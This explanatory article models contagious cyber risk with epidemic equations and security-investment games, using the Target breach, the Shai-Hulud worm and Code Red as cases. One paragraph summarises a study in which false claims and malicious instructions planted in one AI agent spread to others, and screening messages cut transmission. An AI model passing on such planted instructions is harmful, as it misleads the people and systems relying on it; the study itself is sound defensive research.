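# Cyber risk management with epidemic models: contagion and interdependent security investment

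## Contagious cyber risk and the economics of protection

Contagious cyber risk is the risk that an attack on one organisation's computers goes on to harm another organisation. Malware, which is software written to damage, control or steal from a computer system, can spread the harm through any link between the two, such as a shared network, an e-mail, a remote log-in, or a program that one firm writes and another installs. Epidemic models, which come from the study of infectious disease, describe how an infection moves through a network of nodes, such as computers or firms. Economic models predict how much each node's owner will spend on protection when part of the benefit goes to the owners of other nodes.

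The late 2013 attack on the US retailer Target started with Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, according to the US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which draws on press reports and expert analyses. Fazio had remote access to Target's network for billing, contracts and project management. At least two months before the breach, the attackers sent Fazio infected e-mails, and the malware in them appears to have recorded Fazio's log-in details. The attackers used these details to enter Target's network, reach its more sensitive parts and install other malware on the cash registers. They took some 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

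Fazio and Target had very different defences. Investigators told Krebs on Security (2014), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, that Fazio's main tool for finding malware was the free version of a commercial scanner. That version does not monitor a system in real time, and its maker intends it for private individuals. Fazio maintained that its security fully complied with industry practices, which the investigators disputed. Target had firewalls, intrusion detection and tools against data loss, and in September 2013 it was certified as compliant with the card industry's security standard. But its staff did not act on several automatic alarms, and a former manager said that Target rarely asked low-level contractors for a second proof of identity at log-in.

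A better scanner at Fazio might have stopped the attack at the start. Fazio would have borne the cost, but most of the benefit would have gone to Target, its customers and their banks, which raises the question of who should have paid for the scanner.

A stolen log-in passed from Fazio to Target, but the malware on Fazio's machines did not. In other cases the malware itself spreads between firms. Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), first appeared in September 2025 and moves through the packages of ready-made code that software developers share. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026), which draws on the casework of the security firm Sygnia, reports that the malicious code runs automatically on the machine of anyone who installs a poisoned package and searches that machine for passwords and publishing keys. Attackers can use a publishing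 key to poison the victim's own packages and so reach the victim's customers. Some victims had installed their own poisoned packages and risked infecting themselves again during the clean-up. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reported the worm in another package.

### Independent, correlated and interdependent risk

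Not every cyber risk is contagious. Some risks are independent, so a loss at one firm does not affect the chance of a loss at another. *Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* calls these risks idiosyncratic and gives errors within a company as an example. Other risks are correlated, meaning they tend to strike many parties at the same time. *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (Böhme, Laube and Riek, 2019) explains that a common source of correlation is a weakness many firms share, such as a flaw in standard software or an unchanged default password. A risk is interdependent when its size for one party depends on the choices of others, as Target's risk depended on Fazio's choice of scanner.

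A group of 100 firms, each with a 10 percent chance of a loss in a given year, illustrates the difference between correlated and interdependent risk. If the risks are independent, about ten firms suffer a loss in a typical year, and more than 20 do so less than once in a thousand years. If the risks are perfectly correlated, no firm suffers a loss in nine years out of ten, and all 100 do in the tenth. The average is ten losses a year in both cases, so correlation changes only how the losses cluster. With interdependent risk, the 10 percent chance itself can change. It might fall to 6 percent for a firm whose neighbours improve their security, even though the firm has done nothing.

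Correlation and interdependence can occur separately. If attackers exploit a shared software flaw in each firm directly, losses are correlated, but a firm that repairs the flaw protects only itself. A worm that spreads from firm to firm makes risks both interdependent and correlated, which is one reason people confuse the terms. Specialists confuse them too. Böhme, Laube and Riek point to a 2011 article with "correlation" in its title that actually models interdependent risk. Böhme and Schwartz (2010), in *Modeling Cyber-Insurance*, list the two as separate properties. Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, further divide correlation into two tiers, joint failures of many systems within one firm and joint failures across firms. Correlation matters most to insurers, who have to pay all the claims of a bad year, while interdependence matters to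 anyone deciding how much to spend on security.

### Who pays and who benefits

An invented example introduces the economic terms. A contractor has a log-in to a retailer's network, as Fazio had. Each year there is a 20 percent chance that an attacker infects the contractor, which costs the contractor $50,000. Half of the time, the attacker then reaches the retailer and causes a $1 million loss. The retailer also faces attacks from outside, which have a 20 percent chance of succeeding unless it pays $40,000 for a firewall that stops them all. The firewall does not stop an intruder who has the contractor's log-in. A scanner that would keep the contractor free of infection costs $15,000 a year.

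The scanner and the firewall are both self-protection, which is spending that lowers the probability of a loss. Bolot and Lelarge (2008), in *Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security*, contrast it with self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, such as spare capacity that limits the damage when an attacker floods a website with traffic. They acknowledge that the distinction is somewhat artificial because many measures do both. They also distinguish direct losses, caused by an attack on the node itself, from indirect losses, caused by an infection passed on by another node. The retailer's firewall removes its direct losses but not its indirect ones.

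The contractor does not buy the scanner, because it costs $15,000 and would avoid a loss of only $10,000, which is 20 percent of $50,000. The retailer buys its firewall in any case. The yearly costs, including expected losses, are then as follows.

| Contractor's choice | Cost to contractor | Cost to retailer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner | $10,000 | $140,000 | $150,000 |
| Scanner | $15,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |

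Without the scanner, the retailer has an expected indirect loss of $100,000. This loss is an externality, an effect of one party's choice on others that the party does not pay for or get paid for. The contractor's calculation is correct for its own finances, but its choice leaves the two firms together $95,000 worse off.

The outcome in the top row of the table is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The contractor would lose $5,000 by buying the scanner. The retailer would save $40,000 by giving up its firewall, but its chance of losing the $1 million would rise from 10 to 28 percent.

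The retailer could pay for the contractor's scanner itself and still be $85,000 better off, but it would have to do the same for every other supplier with a log-in and check that they all kept their scanners running. If a supermarket chain uses the same contractor and stands to lose as much as the retailer, one scanner protects both, and each firm does best to pay nothing if the other pays. Relying on protection that others pay for is called free riding. Either firm would still gain by paying alone, so one of them may eventually buy the scanner. Where protection costs each firm more than it saves that firm, nobody buys it, as in the two-firm game that Böhme, Laube and Riek use to illustrate the problem.

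### The benchmark of an isolated firm

Judging whether connected firms spend too little on security requires knowing what a firm without neighbours would spend. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the usual benchmark, a model of a single firm protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average financial result.

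Three quantities describe the firm's position. An attack comes with probability t, and a successful one costs λ. Their product, L = tλ, is the potential loss, so L already includes the chance that nobody attacks. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing beyond its existing security. The expected loss without new spending is therefore vL. If the firm spends an extra amount z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), which Gordon and Loeb call the security breach probability function. They assume that every further dollar lowers this probability by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. The firm chooses z to make its net benefit as large as possible:

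net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] L − z

It should go on spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The best amount to spend depends on the shape of S, and Gordon and Loeb worked through two families of functions. In the first, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is and β is at least 1. In one of their examples, L is $400,000, α is 0.00001 and β is 1, so the first $100,000 of spending halves the breach probability. With a vulnerability of one half, the expected loss is $200,000 and the best amount to spend is $41,421, or 20.7 percent of the expected loss. This lowers the breach probability from 50 to about 35 percent and the expected loss to $141,421, leaving the firm about $17,000 better off than if it had spent nothing. Spending $100,000 would halve the expected loss but leave the firm no better off, because the saving would equal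 the cost.

In this first family, optimal spending on additional security is at most 25 percent of the expected loss when β is 1. As β increases, this limit rises toward 1/e, about 37 percent, where e is the base of natural logarithms. In the second family, S = v^(αz + 1), the limit is also 1/e. These results give the rule that a firm should spend at most 37 percent of its expected loss on additional security, though the best amount is often well below that.

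In the second family, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm does best not to spend more on it. With the same L and α as before, extra spending is worthwhile only if v lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. This matters once firms have neighbours, because a firm that is nearly certain to fall to an attack would rationally spend nothing more on security, even though its vulnerability also puts the firms connected to it at risk.

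Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 percent ceiling holds for every function that meets their assumptions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not by constructing functions for which the best spending comes arbitrarily close to 50 percent of the expected loss. When he dropped a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, it came close to 100 percent. His examples describe threats that a firm can remove almost completely for a definite sum, so removing most of the threat is worth the money. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts that Yuliy Baryshnikov and Marc Lelarge later showed independently that the ceiling holds whenever S is log-convex in z, meaning that each further dollar cuts the breach probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar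 before. Whether real security spending behaves like that is an empirical question, and Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's original families of functions matches any real situation.

The model also assumes a single period in which all decisions and losses occur at the same time. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes this assumption for attacks that come in clusters. For contagion, the more serious gap is that the model does not connect the firm to others. Gordon and Loeb suggested later work on externalities and on attackers who adapt their methods to better defences.

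Gordon and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2015 by adding the losses that a breach causes to others. They found that the best spending for society exceeds the firm's own optimum by at most 37 percent of those outside losses, according to the summary in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024). In the example above, suppose that a breach at the firm also causes an expected $200,000 of losses to its customers. The firm, left to itself, would still spend $41,421, but the best amount counting both losses is $100,000.

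This correction accounts for the harm a firm passes on to others, but it treats the firm's own vulnerability, v, as unaffected by its neighbours. That was plainly wrong for Target, because part of its vulnerability lay in an office in Pennsylvania over which it had little control. Once v depends on what other firms spend, each firm's best choice depends on the others' choices, and the calculation for one firm becomes a game between several.

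### How the field developed

Epidemic models of cyber risk and the economics of protection developed separately. From the early 1990s computer scientists adapted models of infectious disease to computer viruses, to track the number of infected machines over time. Economic models followed a decade later. Böhme, Laube and Riek credit Hal Varian with the first model of interdependent security for computers, in 2002, and Kunreuther and Heal with naming the problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003). Kunreuther and Heal, who had circulated a first version in 2002, started from airline security and found that identical parties often face two Nash equilibria, one in which everyone invests in protection and one in which nobody does. Bolot and Lelarge combined the two approaches in 2008 by placing the investment game on a network, where each unprotected node suffers a direct loss with probability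 p and infection crosses each link with probability q. In *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), Lelarge started with the Gordon-Loeb model of a single firm and then connected the firm to others. *A comprehensive model for cyber risk* notes in its review that interdependent security motivated many of the academic papers on cyber insurance until 2010. From about 2018 insurance actuaries began using epidemic models themselves to estimate how large the total losses of a group of connected clients could become.

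## Epidemic models of malware

An epidemic model describes malware by the rates at which nodes catch the infection and recover from it, and leaves out most other details, such as the flaw the malware exploits or the damage it does. Those rates are enough to predict whether the malware will spread or die out, and roughly how many nodes it will reach. *Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* recommends such models for contagious risk because the usual actuarial methods assume that clients suffer losses independently.

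### The SIS model

In the SIS model, a node is either susceptible or infected, and a node that recovers can catch the same infection again. Na, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risk Management and Mitigation via Controlled Stochastic SIS Dynamics*, use a version with three rates. Let i be the share of nodes that are infected at a given time, so that 1 − i is the share still susceptible. Three things change i:

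- Attackers outside the network infect each susceptible node at a rate α, for example through malicious e-mails. This adds α(1 − i) to the infected share each day.
- Infected nodes pass the malware on. Each would infect β others a day if all the others were susceptible. Only a share 1 − i is susceptible, so this adds βi(1 − i).
- Infected nodes recover at a rate γ, which removes γi. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

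Together these terms give the equation of the model:

di/dt = α(1 − i) + βi(1 − i) − γi

The letters α and β are unrelated to the α and β in Gordon and Loeb's formulas. Na and colleagues also let the infection rate vary randomly, but the examples below omit this variation.

Suppose nobody attacks from outside (α = 0) and a few nodes in a large network already have the malware. Almost all the other nodes are susceptible, so the infected share grows at the rate β − γ. The infection spreads if β is larger than γ and dies out if β is smaller. Epidemiologists usually express this condition through the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected node causes when all others are susceptible. An infected node infects β others a day for 1/γ days, so the reproduction number is β/γ, and the infection spreads if this is above 1.

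Above the threshold, growth slows as infected nodes meet more and more nodes that already have the malware. It stops when new infections equal recoveries, that is, when βi(1 − i) = γi. Solving for i gives the steady state:

i = 1 − γ/β

With an infection rate of 0.3 a day and a recovery rate of 0.1 a day, the reproduction number is 3. If 1 percent of computers are infected at the start, the share rises to about 7 percent after 10 days, 30 percent after 20 days and 57 percent after 30 days, and levels off at 67 percent. In a network of 1,000 computers, 667 are then infected. They make 200 attempts a day to infect others, but two thirds of the attempts hit computers that are already infected. The other 67 succeed, and because 67 computers also recover each day, the number infected stays the same.

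Immune computers slow the spread in the same way. If two thirds of computers are immune from the start, two of the three attempts an infected computer makes before it recovers will fail, so it causes only one new infection on average. Any larger immune share stops the spread. This critical share, 1 − γ/β, equals the infected share in the steady state, because two thirds of all attempts fail in both cases. The remaining third of the computers are then safe from an outbreak without protection of their own, so their owners have a reason to free ride.

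Attacks from outside remove the sharp threshold because they keep reintroducing the infection. Suppose they infect 1 percent of the susceptible nodes each day, β is 0.05 and γ is still 0.1. The reproduction number is 0.5, so the malware would die out without outside attacks. With them, about 15 percent of the nodes are infected in the steady state, compared with 9 percent if infected nodes did not infect others.

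### Malware that leaves immunity behind

In the SIR model, a node that recovers stays immune. With s for the susceptible share and r for the recovered share, and again without outside attack, the equations are:

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

The infected share grows only while s is above γ/β. Recovered nodes never become susceptible again, so s can only fall, and every outbreak ends. With the same rates as before and a very small initial infection, the infected share peaks at about 30 percent, when a third of the nodes are still susceptible. It then falls to zero, by which time 94 percent of the nodes have had the malware. Van Mieghem (2014), in *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks and an upper bound*, proved that for the same network, rates and starting point, a node is never more likely to be infected at a given moment under SIR than under SIS.

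The SIR model suits a single worm that exploits a single flaw, because the repair that removes the worm usually closes the flaw as well. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, rejected the SIS model for individual worms for this reason. SIS fits better where a clean-up leaves the entry point open, or where the threat is a stream of different attacks. A cleaned laptop can be infected again by a fraudulent e-mail a week later, and some victims of the Shai-Hulud worm risked reinfection from their own packages. Some malware requires both models, such as Code Red, a 2001 worm that stayed only in a server's memory. A restart removed it but left the server open to reinfection, while a patch (a software repair that closes the flaw) made the server immune.

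### Infection along the links of a network

Both models so far let any node infect any other. Most firms have direct links to only a few others, and a contact matrix records which. It has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes have a link and a 0 where they do not. Let b be the rate at which the infection crosses a single link. Early in an outbreak, the probability x that a given node is infected changes at approximately this rate:

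dx/dt = b × (sum of x over the node's neighbours) − γx

The equations for all the nodes together depend on the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix, λ. It measures how fast the number of possible routes through the network multiplies with each additional step. The infection grows at the rate bλ − γ, so it spreads if

b/γ > 1/λ

If every node has d links, λ equals d, and the condition reduces to the earlier one with β = bd. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) formally defines the threshold as the point below which the infection dies out exponentially and above which it persists and can break out across the network. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extended the result to a wide range of epidemic models, including SIS and SIR. In all of them, the shape of the network affects the threshold only through λ.

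Hubs, meaning nodes with many more links than the rest, raise λ sharply. In a ring of 101 computers, each computer has links to its two neighbours. In a star of the same size, one server has links to 100 computers that have no other links. The average computer has about two links in both networks, but λ is 2 for the ring and 10, the square root of 100, for the star. An infection can therefore take hold in the star at a fifth of the transmission rate it needs in the ring. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) adds that λ cannot exceed the number of links the best-connected node has, so λ cannot be large if every node has only a few links.

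The star also shows that protection does the most good at the server. Making the server immune leaves the 100 computers with no links, and λ falls to zero. Halving λ without protecting the server would require making 75 of the 100 computers immune.

The eigenvalue condition is approximate because it treats the infections of neighbouring nodes as independent. Van Mieghem showed that the exact threshold is never lower than 1/λ. An operator who keeps b/γ below 1/λ is therefore safe from a lasting outbreak, but a network somewhat above that value may be safe too. The approximation is very good when every node is linked to every other but poor for a star, so the fivefold difference in the example overstates the danger of the hub. Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2016), in *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models*, obtained a tighter condition by also tracking the probability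 that two neighbours are both infected.

In a finite network without outside attack, even an SIS infection eventually dies out, because at some point all infected nodes happen to recover before any of them infects another. Well above the epidemic threshold, this can take so long that the steady state is still the useful prediction.

### One chance per link

Economists who study security investment often use a simpler version that leaves out time. An infected node gets one chance to infect each neighbour, succeeds with a fixed probability q, and then takes no further part. Epidemiologists call this a Reed-Frost process. It gives the same result as deciding in advance, by a separate random draw for each link, whether the infection can cross it. The victims are the nodes that attackers infect directly and every node connected to them through links the infection can cross. Bolot and Lelarge's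 network game uses this process, with p as the probability of a direct loss.

Suppose each firm has a 10 percent chance (p) of being infected directly, and an infected firm has a 50 percent chance (q) of infecting each firm it is linked to. An isolated firm then has a 10 percent chance of infection, while two firms linked only to each other each have a 14.5 percent chance. If one central firm is linked to ten others, its chance is 46 percent. Each of the ten outer firms has a 29 percent chance, even with only one link, because infections at the other nine can reach it through the central firm.

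An outbreak can become large if the average victim infects more than one other node. In a network with few loops where every node has d links, a victim caught the infection through one link and can pass it on through the other d − 1, so the condition is q(d − 1) > 1, where q is the probability that the infection crosses a given link. When q is 50 percent, networks with four links per node are above the threshold and those with two are below it.

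In terms of the SIR model's rates, q is b/(b + γ), the probability that the infection crosses a link before the infected node recovers. If b is 0.03 and γ is 0.1 a day, q is 23 percent, and tripling the recovery rate γ cuts it to 9 percent.

### Where a security measure enters

Most security measures change one or more of three quantities in these models. An e-mail filter lowers the chance of direct infection, which is α in the SIS model and p in the one-shot version. Limiting a supplier's log-in to the few systems it needs lowers the chance of transmission, β or q. Detecting and removing malware faster raises the recovery rate γ, which leaves less time for transmission.

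How much each measure helps depends on how contagious the malware already is. The table gives the steady-state share of infected nodes in the SIS model when outside attacks infect 1 percent of the susceptible nodes a day and the recovery rate is 0.1. Contagion is strong in one column (β of 0.3) and weak in the other (β of 0.05).

| Measure | Infected share, strong contagion | Infected share, weak contagion |
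|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 15% |
| Halve outside attack rate | 67% | 8% |
| Halve transmission rate | 42% | 11% |
| Double recovery rate | 39% | 6% |

Blocking half of the outside attacks nearly halves the infected share when contagion is weak, but barely reduces it when contagion is strong, because the malware keeps circulating inside the network without new outside attacks. How much a firm's e-mail filter helps therefore depends on how well the firms around it contain their own infections.

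In the model of Na and colleagues, preventive protection makes an infected node less likely to send malware and a susceptible node less likely to let it in. Protection that halves the outside attack rate therefore cuts the transmission rate to a quarter. In the strong-contagion example, this lowers the infected share from 68 to 13 percent. A measure that worked only on incoming traffic would halve both rates and leave about 39 percent infected.

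### Code Red and the fit to early worms

The Code Red worm was an early opportunity to compare these equations with a real outbreak. It attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software through a flaw made public on 18 June 2001. An infected server probed random internet addresses and infected any vulnerable server it found. The first version, seen on 13 July, infected few machines because a programming error made every copy probe the same addresses. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted the machines that sent probes to addresses where no computer existed. They found that the worm infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours, and over 2,000 a minute at its peak.

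Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described the outbreak with the SIS equation without outside attack or recovery:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Here a is the infected share of the vulnerable servers and K is the number of servers that one infected server finds and infects per hour at the start. The solution is an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and flattens as a approaches 1. Staniford and colleagues fitted it to the hourly number of probes reaching one organisation's network and estimated K at about 1.8 per hour. At that rate the number of infected servers doubles every 23 minutes at first.

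The worm's code made it stop spreading at midnight UTC and start again on 1 August. This time K was only about 0.7. The code had not changed, and random probes find fewer victims when fewer servers are vulnerable, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little less than 40 percent of what it had been.

The curve fits the first hours well. Moore and Shannon observed exponential growth from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC on 19 July and judged the fit reasonable on the surface. They attributed the later discrepancies to the programmed stop and to owners repairing or isolating machines during the day.

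Those discrepancies affect estimates of the outbreak's size. The curve of Staniford and colleagues puts the infected share at about 98 percent by 19:00 UTC, and they concluded that the worm had found nearly all the servers it could. Zou and colleagues pointed out that the number of probes fell in the last hours before midnight, which the simple curve cannot explain. They extended the SIR model to account for owners patching or disconnecting machines, including ones the worm had not yet reached, and for the worm's own traffic congesting the network and slowing its spread. This model fit the data better and put the infected share at 19:00 at about 60 percent. A worm's early growth is therefore weak evidence of how far it will spread.

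Later worms were harder to fit. Code Red II sent seven of every eight probes to addresses near its own, and Staniford and colleagues found that a model of its spread would need data on how vulnerable machines cluster. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, probably used at least five methods of spreading. The good fit is therefore limited to the first hours of worms that pick their targets at random.

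*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents, programs built on language models that act on messages from one another. It assumes that an agent that has accepted a false claim has a fixed chance per round of passing it to each agent that reads its messages, and that agents drop the claim at a constant rate. The model closely matched the spread of a neutral code word among five agents, and matched traces of attacks with malicious instructions more loosely. A false claim planted with a coordinating agent reached all the others, while one planted with a subordinate reached 10 to 16 percent. Screening the messages cut the fitted chance of transmission from 0.42 to 0.07 in one set-up. The eigenvalue condition fails for some arrangements. In a one-way chain of agents, λ is zero, which predicts no growth, yet the code word reached 92 percent of the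 agents.

### Where the analogy with disease fails

People catch influenza from someone nearby, but a server infected with Code Red could probe any address on the internet. The worm's growth depended on how many of those addresses belonged to vulnerable servers. Zou and colleagues calculated that with fewer than a million such servers online, a copy of the worm needed more than 4,000 probes on average to find one. Links and hubs don't affect this kind of spread, so the network threshold does not apply. The network models that IBM researchers developed in the early 1990s suited the viruses of that time, which spread on shared disks. Links have become important again for malware such as Shai-Hulud, which spreads through shared code. The choice between a network model and one without links therefore depends on how the malware finds its victims.

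The SIR model also assumes that nodes become immune one at a time, and only after an infection. A software update can make many machines immune within hours, whether or not they have had the malware, and a constant recovery rate cannot describe such a jump. But updates work only if owners install them. The flaw behind Code Red had been public for a month when the worm took off, and the worm returned every month afterwards, in growing numbers that Staniford and colleagues could not explain.

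Attackers can correct a worm's faults, whereas biological viruses mutate at random. The version of Code Red that infected 359,000 machines appeared six days after a faulty first version. Nimda's creators designed it to enter through back doors that Code Red II had left on infected machines. Staniford and colleagues also warned that attackers could list likely targets beforehand and so skip the slow early phase of an outbreak, leaving defenders minutes to respond. Attackers therefore partly determine the infection rate, and an estimate from one outbreak may not hold for the next.

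Defenders also react to the outbreak. In *Selfish Response to Epidemic Propagation*, Theodorakopoulos, Le Boudec and Baras (2010) model users who review their protection from time to time, buying it if the infected share is high enough to make it worth the cost and dropping it if not. Suppose the infection and recovery rates are again 0.3 and 0.1 a day and protection costs a fifth as much as an infection. If users never reviewed their choice, this would be the SIR model and the infection would die out. If they review it every 50 days on average, 11 percent are infected in the steady state, and if they do so every 20 days or more often, 20 percent are. More frequent reviews lead to more infections because users learn sooner that the danger has passed and drop their protection. The infected share cannot settle above 20 percent in this example, since at that level the expected cost of an infection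 equals the price of protection.

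## The investment game between connected firms

In the example of the contractor and the retailer, only the contractor could harm the other firm. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, either firm can harm the other, so each has to guess what the other will do to work out its own best choice. Kunreuther and Heal started from the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Terrorists had checked the bomb in on another airline in Malta, and it changed planes in Frankfurt and London without inspection. Better screening of the bags Pan Am itself checked in would not have found it.

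### Two firms

Each firm decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay c for protection. A firm that does not pay has a probability p of a direct loss of L, and a probability q of causing a loss of L at the other firm. Here q is the probability of the whole chain of events, from the failure at one firm to the loss at the other, whereas in the one-shot network model it was only the probability that an existing infection crosses a link.

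Protection removes a firm's direct losses and keeps it from harming the other firm, but it does not stop losses that the other firm passes on. Economists call this weak protection, while strong protection also blocks passed-on losses. A firm can suffer the loss only once. The table gives each firm's expected cost, with the numbers for Kunreuther and Heal's example, in which p is 0.1, q is 0.2, L is 1,000 and c is 95.

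| | Firm B invests | Firm B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A invests | A: c = 95; B: c = 95 | A: c + qL = 295; B: pL = 100 |
| Firm A does not invest | A: pL = 100; B: c + qL = 295 | A and B: pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

If B invests, A should invest when c is less than pL, as an isolated firm would. If B does not invest, A should invest when

c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL

which simplifies to

c < pL(1 − q)

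The extra factor, 1 − q, appears because B causes the loss anyway with probability q, in which case A's protection saves nothing. In the example, protection is worth 100 to A if B invests and 80 if B does not. At a price of 95, A should therefore invest only if it expects B to invest, and the same holds for B. The game has two Nash equilibria. In one, both firms invest and each pays 95. In the other, neither invests and each has an expected cost of 280.

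Both firms prefer the first equilibrium, but investing is the riskier choice. A firm that invests while the other does not loses 15 compared with not investing, while a firm that does not invest while the other does loses only 5 compared with investing. A firm should therefore invest only if it thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to invest.

The result depends on the assumption that a firm can suffer the loss only once. If each failure did its full damage regardless of any other, protection would be worth 100 to A whatever B did, and each firm could decide without considering the other. The assumption suits events such as bankruptcy or the theft of an entire customer list, but it suits malware less well if every infection requires its own clean-up.

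Investments in this game are strategic complements, meaning that a firm wants to invest more when others do. The scanner that protected both the retailer and the supermarket was a case of strategic substitutes, in which a firm wants to invest less when others invest more. Firms in Kunreuther and Heal's game hold back because they expect others to hold back, not because they free ride on others' protection, and this difference matters for the remedy.

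### Coordination problem or prisoner's dilemma

In Kunreuther and Heal's example, a firm wants to invest if it is sure the other will, which economists call a coordination problem. If protection costs more than 100, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does best by not investing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both invested. At a price of 150, for instance, a firm saves 50 by not investing if the other invests, and 70 if the other does not. Neither invests, so each has an expected cost of 280, although each would have paid only 150 if both had invested.

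| Price of protection | What the firms do | What would cost them least |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | Both invest | Both invest |
| 80 to 100 | Both invest or neither does | Both invest |
| 100 to 280 | Neither invests | Both invest |
| Above 280 | Neither invests | Neither invests |

In general, the limits are pL(1 − q), pL and pL + (1 − p)qL. At one point, both versions of the working paper give the range with two equilibria as pL < c < pL(1 − q), which no price can satisfy because pL is larger than pL(1 − q).

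When protection costs between 80 and 100, each firm will invest if it is convinced that the other will. An industry association could convince them, and neither firm would then have a reason to break the agreement. Between 100 and 280, each firm would gain by breaking it, so the agreement needs enforcement or a change in costs, such as a tax on unprotected firms or a single insurer that covers them all. A policy designed for the wrong problem can fail. For example, an information campaign does nothing for firms in the higher range, which face a prisoner's dilemma. Which problem firms face depends on the price of protection and the size of the losses, and firms often know neither very well.

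Identical firms always make the same choice. If investing is worthwhile for a firm that still has an unprotected neighbour, it must also be worthwhile for that neighbour, because all of the neighbour's own neighbours are protected. Firms with different costs can choose differently. For example, if protection costs one firm 120 and the other 70, the second invests and the first does not, whatever each expects the other to do.

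*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same externality to derive underinvestment in the security of AI agents in finance.

### Ten firms, and two forms of contagion

With n firms, a protected firm can still suffer a loss from any of the n − 1 others. Let X be the expected value of that loss when none of the others invests. Investing then costs c + X and not investing costs pL + (1 − p)X, so a firm should invest regardless of what it expects of others if

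c < p(L − X)

The size of X depends on how many firms one failure can reach. In the airline case, a bomb can explode on only one plane. An unprotected airline passes a loss to some other airline with probability q, so each of the n − 1 others suffers it with probability q/(n − 1). With ten airlines and q = 0.2, a protected airline escapes harm from one unprotected airline with probability 1 − 0.2/9, and from all nine with probability (1 − 0.2/9)⁹, or 0.817. X is therefore 183, and an airline invests regardless of what the others do only if protection costs less than about 82. The April 2002 working paper gives X as 18.4, roughly a tenth of the correct value, but its cost limit of 81.6 is almost exactly right.

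In the computer case, one infected machine can infect all the others, each with probability q. A protected machine escapes infection from nine unprotected ones with probability 0.8⁹, or 0.134. X is 866, and owners invest regardless of what others do only if protection costs less than about 13. The table shows this cost limit for groups of different sizes. If all the other machines are protected, protection is worth 100 at any group size.

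| Number of firms | Limit if a failure reaches one other firm | Limit if a failure can reach all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 81 | 41 |
| 10 | 82 | 13 |
| 20 | 82 | 1 |

In the airline case, more airlines mean more sources of danger, but each source is less likely to hit any particular airline, and the two effects nearly cancel out. In the computer case, each additional unprotected machine adds to the danger for all. As the number of these machines grows, a loss caused by another machine becomes almost certain, and protection against direct attacks becomes almost worthless to its owner. In a large enough group, investing therefore cannot be a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do. The working paper's claim covers any positive price, but it is a result about the limit as the group grows, and ten owners would all invest if protection cost 10.

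Everyone investing is an equilibrium at any price below 100, however large the group. The range of prices at which nobody investing is also an equilibrium widens as the group grows, from between 80 and 100 with two computers to between 13 and 100 with ten.

These numbers fit airlines better than computers. In the December 2002 version, Kunreuther and Heal add that q cannot exceed p for a virus, because a computer has to catch the virus before it can pass it on. Their example uses p = 0.2 and q = 0.1. With ten firms, the limits are 181 in the airline case and 77 in the computer case, compared with 200 when all the other firms have protection. The gap is smaller but still large.

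The computer case also assumes that every machine can reach every other. Kunreuther and Heal relax this assumption for fires in apartment buildings, which usually spread only to nearby floors. If a firm has three unprotected neighbours, the limit is 100 × 0.8³, or about 51, however large the network is. But in the game, a failure spreads only one step, so a firm that suffers an indirect loss never infects anyone else. If infections spread further, the limit would fall again.

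### Tipping and cascades

If firms differ, one of them may be able to move the whole group from the bad equilibrium to the good one, which economists call tipping. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the game to unequal firms, and a 2004 paper by Kunreuther and Heal gives an example with three airlines and a loss of 1,000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10 percent chance of a direct loss and a 10 percent chance of passing a loss to each of the others. For airline 3, these chances are 20 and 30 percent. Protection costs 85 for airlines 1 and 2, and 200 for airline 3.

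If nobody else invests, protection saves airline 1 an expected 100 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 63, which is less than the price of 85. The same is true of airline 2. Airline 3 would save 162 but pay 200. So nobody invests, and the expected costs are 433 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 352 for airline 3.

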